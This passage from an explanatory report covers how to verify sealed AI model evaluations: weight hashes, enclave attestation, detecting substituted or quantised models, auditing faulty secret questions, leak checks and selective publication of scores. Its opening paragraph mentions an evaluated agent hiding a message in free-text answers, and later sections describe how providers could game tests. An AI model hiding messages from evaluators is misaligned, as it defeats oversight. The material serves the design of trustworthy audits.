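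Limiting the results helps here too. An agent that writes its own answers can hide a message in them, and a thousand pages of free text leave plenty of room for one. If only the score comes out, the agent can influence at most the 10 bits that encode it.

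## Checking that the right model was tested on sound questions

If an evaluator can't inspect the weights, it may not notice that the model owner has supplied a safer model than the one it sells. The owner may also not notice that some reference answers are wrong, because it can't read the questions. Outsiders can't see the weights or the questions, so they need other evidence that a score belongs to a particular model and that the questions were sound.

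### Tying a score to a model

A model's weights are a set of files, so the owner can hash them and publish the hash before the test. This commits the owner to one version without revealing it, because nobody can guess many gigabytes of numbers. The enclave then ties the score to that version:

1. It decrypts the weights it receives and hashes them.
2. It compares the result with the published hash and stops if they differ.
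3. It runs the approved test.
4. It hashes together the weights' hash, the hash of the questions and grading code, and the score. It puts the result in the attestation's free field, and the chip signs the report.

If the signed result contains the hash published for a model's weights, the enclave tested those weights, provided that the chip and the approved software worked correctly. But a hash doesn't show how much two models differ. Converting the weights to another file format changes the hash as completely as removing all the safety training.

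A zero-knowledge proof can do a similar job without a trusted chip. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) describes proofs that a model with fixed, private weights achieved a stated score. The method uses public test data, so it protects the owner's weights but not an evaluator's questions.

### Attestable Audits

In *Attestable Audits* (2025), Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues designed a system that covers both the test and later use of the model. The model owner and the auditor send encrypted weights, questions and grading code to an enclave, which runs the test and publishes a signed result in a public log. To offer the model to customers later, the owner runs it in another enclave, which checks that the weights match the log. Each answer comes with a signed statement that links the model, the prompt, the answer and the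 audit score.

The researchers tried the audit on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. They gave it 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions), XSum (news articles to summarise) and ToxicChat (user messages, some of which try to provoke harmful replies). The enclave had no GPU and little memory, so they quantised the model, storing each weight in 4 bits instead of the 16 they used on a GPU.

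| | Enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 8 cores | No enclave, GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Cost of 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| Correct answers on MMLU | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic replies on ToxicChat | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |

The enclave ran only 10% slower than the same number of unprotected cores, but it cost 2.2 times as much because it needed a larger machine. The paper also gives the enclave's cost as 21.7 times that of a GPU, but that ratio matches the price of the unprotected four-core machine. By the prices in the table, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. These figures are a poor guide to current costs, since later tests on confidential GPUs found slowdowns of less than 10%.

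Quantisation remains a problem because the design lets an owner test a compressed model and sell the full one, with a signed statement that the first came from the second. Schnabl and colleagues call the audit of the compressed model a valid approximation, but the compressed model scored 7.5 points lower on MMLU than the full model did on the GPU, although the two runs also differed in how much text the model could take in. In a test of dangerous capabilities, such a gap could make the product look safer than it is, so the owner should submit the version it will sell.

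Anyone who builds such a system also has to make sure the signature covers the score. According to the paper's text, it does, but the audit pseudocode lists only the model and test hashes as signed data.

### From the tested model to the one customers use

A commercial chatbot includes more than the model's weights. The owner adds a system prompt (instructions the model reads before each conversation) and filters that block certain requests or answers. Other software may send easy requests to a cheaper model. The owner can change any of these without changing the hash of the weights. If the owner loosens a filter after a test, the published score may make the service look safer than it is.

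*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined what nine AI developers disclose about changes to models already in service. Seven published numerical safety results, but none gave outsiders enough information to confirm that the version in service was the one in its safety documents. All nine offered dated or numbered model names, but only five documented a name that always refers to the same version, and only two published a list of which version each general name currently referred to. For example, DeepSeek kept the name deepseek-chat from May 2024 while replacing the model behind it several times. The study used only public information, so regulators may know more.

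Outsiders can't reliably detect a substituted model from its answers alone. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, trained classifiers to distinguish the output of four models from that of their quantised versions. The classifiers' accuracy was about 50%, no better than guessing. A dishonest provider could also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model. Token probabilities give stronger evidence, but many APIs don't return them.

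An auditor may also falsely accuse an honest provider, because the provider can run the same model with different settings from the auditor's. *API-TAIL* (2026), which looks for providers that substitute a cheaper model in only some of their answers, sets a 10% limit on false alarms for any honest provider. At that rate, an alarm justifies investigating a provider further, but it isn't enough evidence to support an accusation.

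An auditor with the weights can use a stronger check, described in *DiFR* (2025), which runs the model again on the same prompt and tests whether it would have chosen the same tokens. This is easiest at "temperature zero", a setting at which the model always picks the most probable token, but a provider could cheat by using the genuine model only for requests with that setting. At other settings, the auditor also needs the random numbers used to generate each answer. Outsiders can't use the method on a closed model, though an enclave that already holds the weights could in principle make the comparison for them.

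The strongest link is to serve customers from enclaves, as Schnabl and colleagues propose, and to include the system prompt and filters in what the enclave reports. A customer might then see:

| Part of the system | Hash in the test | Hash in the public service |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 7c1e… | 7c1e… |
| System prompt | 90ab… | 90ab… |
| Filter | 33d2… | e815… |

The customer would know that the filter had changed since the test, but not whether the change mattered. A company may update its filters often, so the parties need a rule for when to test again. Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers: a change in what the system can do, a measurable drift in its behaviour, and a change to an important component.

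Moving a large public service into enclaves would take a lot of work. Until a developer does so, it could publish a signed list of these hashes for its service. The list would only be a promise, but it would be precise enough for an inspector or a whistleblower to show if the developer broke it.

### Errors in restricted questions

A hash can show that the questions stayed the same, but they may have been wrong from the start. FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark from the research organisation Epoch AI, shows how many errors a restricted test can contain. Expert mathematicians wrote and checked the problems, most of which are private. In May 2026 a notice in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. After a human review, Epoch AI released a new version on 12 June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* gives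 these totals:

| | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Share affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 43% |
| Tier 4, the hardest | 50 | 12 | 7 | 38% |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 42% |

If all these faults had been wrong answers in the key, a perfect mathematician would have scored 58%. According to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a news summary, the corrections raised scores but left the rankings broadly similar. That is plausible, since a wrong key penalises every model that finds the right answer. But such errors matter more when a test has a fixed threshold. If a regulator treats any model that scores above 60% as dangerous, a faulty key could stop every model from scoring that high.

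Secrecy was part of the cause because it limited who could check the problems, but they are also very hard to check. OpenAI had commissioned the first 300 problems, and Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that Epoch AI could not share them with anyone else without OpenAI's written permission. OpenAI had most of the problems and solutions, but giving access to one company with a stake in the results is no substitute for a systematic review.

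### Auditing a hidden test

The most thorough method is to have independent experts, bound by a confidentiality agreement, answer every question without seeing the reference answer. Someone then has to work out who is right wherever an expert's answer differs from the reference. This is expensive, and each reviewer is another person who could leak the questions. A language model can help find suspect questions, as at Epoch AI, but an evaluator with hazardous questions should run it on its own machines or in an enclave to avoid exposing them to another company.

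A cheaper method is to open a random sample. Rajore and colleagues, who built the TRUCE platform, describe an auditor who picks items by number and asks the evaluator to show them. If a share *g* of the items is good, the probability that *k* random items are all good is about *g*<sup>*k*</sup>. A test with 5% faulty items would therefore pass a check of 100 items with a probability of

0.95<sup>100</sup> = 0.006.

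Far fewer items are enough to rule out a very poor test:

| Share of faulty items to rule out | Items that must all be good, for a 1% risk of error |
|---|---|
| 5% | 90 |
| 10% | 44 |
| 20% | 21 |
| 42%, as in FrontierMath | 9 |

The calculation assumes that the auditor recognises every fault. A typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days, so working through even nine could take a week. The evaluator also has to accept that the auditor will see the sampled questions.

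A dishonest evaluator could replace the items the auditor picks with better ones. Rajore and colleagues prevent this with commitments, which fix each item without revealing it. The evaluator can commit to the items by hashing each one together with a long random number and giving the auditor the hashes before the auditor chooses. The random number stops anyone from guessing a short question from its hash. To open an item, the evaluator reveals the text and the number, and the auditor checks that they produce the same hash.

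The evaluator could still show the auditor one set of questions and use another in the test. An enclave can easily prevent this because its software can check every item against its commitment before the run. Publishing the commitments in advance also stops the evaluator from changing a question or its answer after seeing how the model replied.

If nobody may read even a sample, the enclave can run an approved audit program on the whole set and release only the result. The program could find duplicate questions, missing answers, or a multiple-choice test in which the answer is nearly always B, but it finds only the kinds of faults it was written to detect. Rajore and colleagues acknowledge that their methods may miss problems.

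After an evaluator stops using ordinary questions, it can also publish them with the random numbers, so that anyone can check the questions for errors and confirm that they were the ones used. Hazardous questions have to stay secret. The evaluator should keep the model's original answers, encrypted if necessary, so that it can correct old scores without running the model again.

### Questions that leaked before the run

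An enclave can show how the parties handled the questions during one run, but not whether the model had seen them before. If an evaluator sent the same questions through an ordinary API two years ago, the model's owner may have trained on them since, so the score could be inflated even if the run is attested.

An evaluator can check whether test questions have leaked to a model by comparing its scores on those questions with its scores on a reserve set, such as the one SecureBio keeps. The evaluator should pick the reserve at random from a larger pool, since the two groups could otherwise differ in difficulty, and keep it away from all models until the comparison.

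Suppose a model gets 80% of 300 used questions right and 62% of 50 reserve questions. Chance alone would typically shift the difference between two such groups by about 7 points, so an 18-point gap is good evidence of a leak, but a 10-point gap would not be. Testing on a small reserve can therefore reveal serious contamination but can't rule out mild contamination.

Epoch AI planned a partial reserve for FrontierMath consisting of 50 problems for which OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions. This would prevent OpenAI from copying the answers into its training data, but its mathematicians could still solve the problems. A stronger reserve keeps the questions secret too. The evaluator still has to replace them from time to time, because every use through an API exposes them and every published score reveals a little about them.

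### Choosing among secret runs

A score can mislead even when the model is genuine, the questions are sound and nothing has leaked, because an owner can test many versions in private and publish the most flattering result. In a safety test, that may be the lowest score. If 20 versions would each give dangerous answers to 20% of all possible questions, and their mistakes were independent, the lowest score on a 400-question test would be about 16% by chance.

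*The Leaderboard Illusion*, a study of the voting site Chatbot Arena, provides evidence that companies test this way. It found 27 private models from Meta on the site in the month before Meta released Llama 4. The researchers also submitted two identical copies of a model, which received ratings of 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model received 1,097 and 1,059.

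LMArena, which operates the site, disputed the study. *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* points out that the margins of error for the identical copies overlap, and that the size of the simulated advantage depends on how much the researchers assumed the versions would vary. It estimates the gain at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes arrive. The criticism of the simulation is fair, and the study gives inconsistent figures for the advantage, about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. But overlapping margins don't refute the main argument, because a company that picks the higher of two scores still benefits even if they differ only by chance.

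New votes correct the error on Chatbot Arena. A sealed test has a fixed set of questions and may produce only one published score, so the error remains unless the evaluator tests the chosen version again on new questions.

The study also found no guarantee that the version on the leaderboard was the one the public could use. *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, a press report, says that the high rank of Meta's Maverick model in April 2025 puzzled users, and that Meta may have entered a version tuned for conversation. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* gives the site's rules as of April 2026. A company that wants a leaderboard score for a model before its public release must confirm in writing that the tested and released versions are identical. The site removes the model if they differ, and marks scores from private testing as preliminary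 until enough new votes arrive. Companies may still test several versions in private.

For sealed tests, the enclave could record the start of every run in a public log before loading the questions. An owner could still switch off a machine when a test was going badly, but readers of the log would see a run without a result. The log needs to name the company behind each run, or an owner could hide failures under another name.

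### A checklist for readers

| What to look for in the report of a sealed test | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| A hash of the weights, published before the test and repeated in the signed result | The owner could otherwise supply a different model |
| The system prompt, filters and quantisation used, and whether customers get the same | The score may not apply to the public service |
| The date of the test, and which later changes require a new one | The owner may have changed the system since |
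| Commitments to the questions and grading code, dated before the run | The evaluator could otherwise alter the test afterwards |
| Who checked the questions, how many they checked and how many faults they found | A low score may reflect a faulty answer key |
| Who had seen the questions before, and the score on an unused reserve | A high score may reflect memorised answers |
| The number of versions tested and runs started, including abandoned ones | The published score may be the most flattering of many |
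| The number of questions and the margin of error | A difference of a few points may be chance |
| Who paid for the test, who owns the questions and who could block publication | An interested party may have controlled what readers see |
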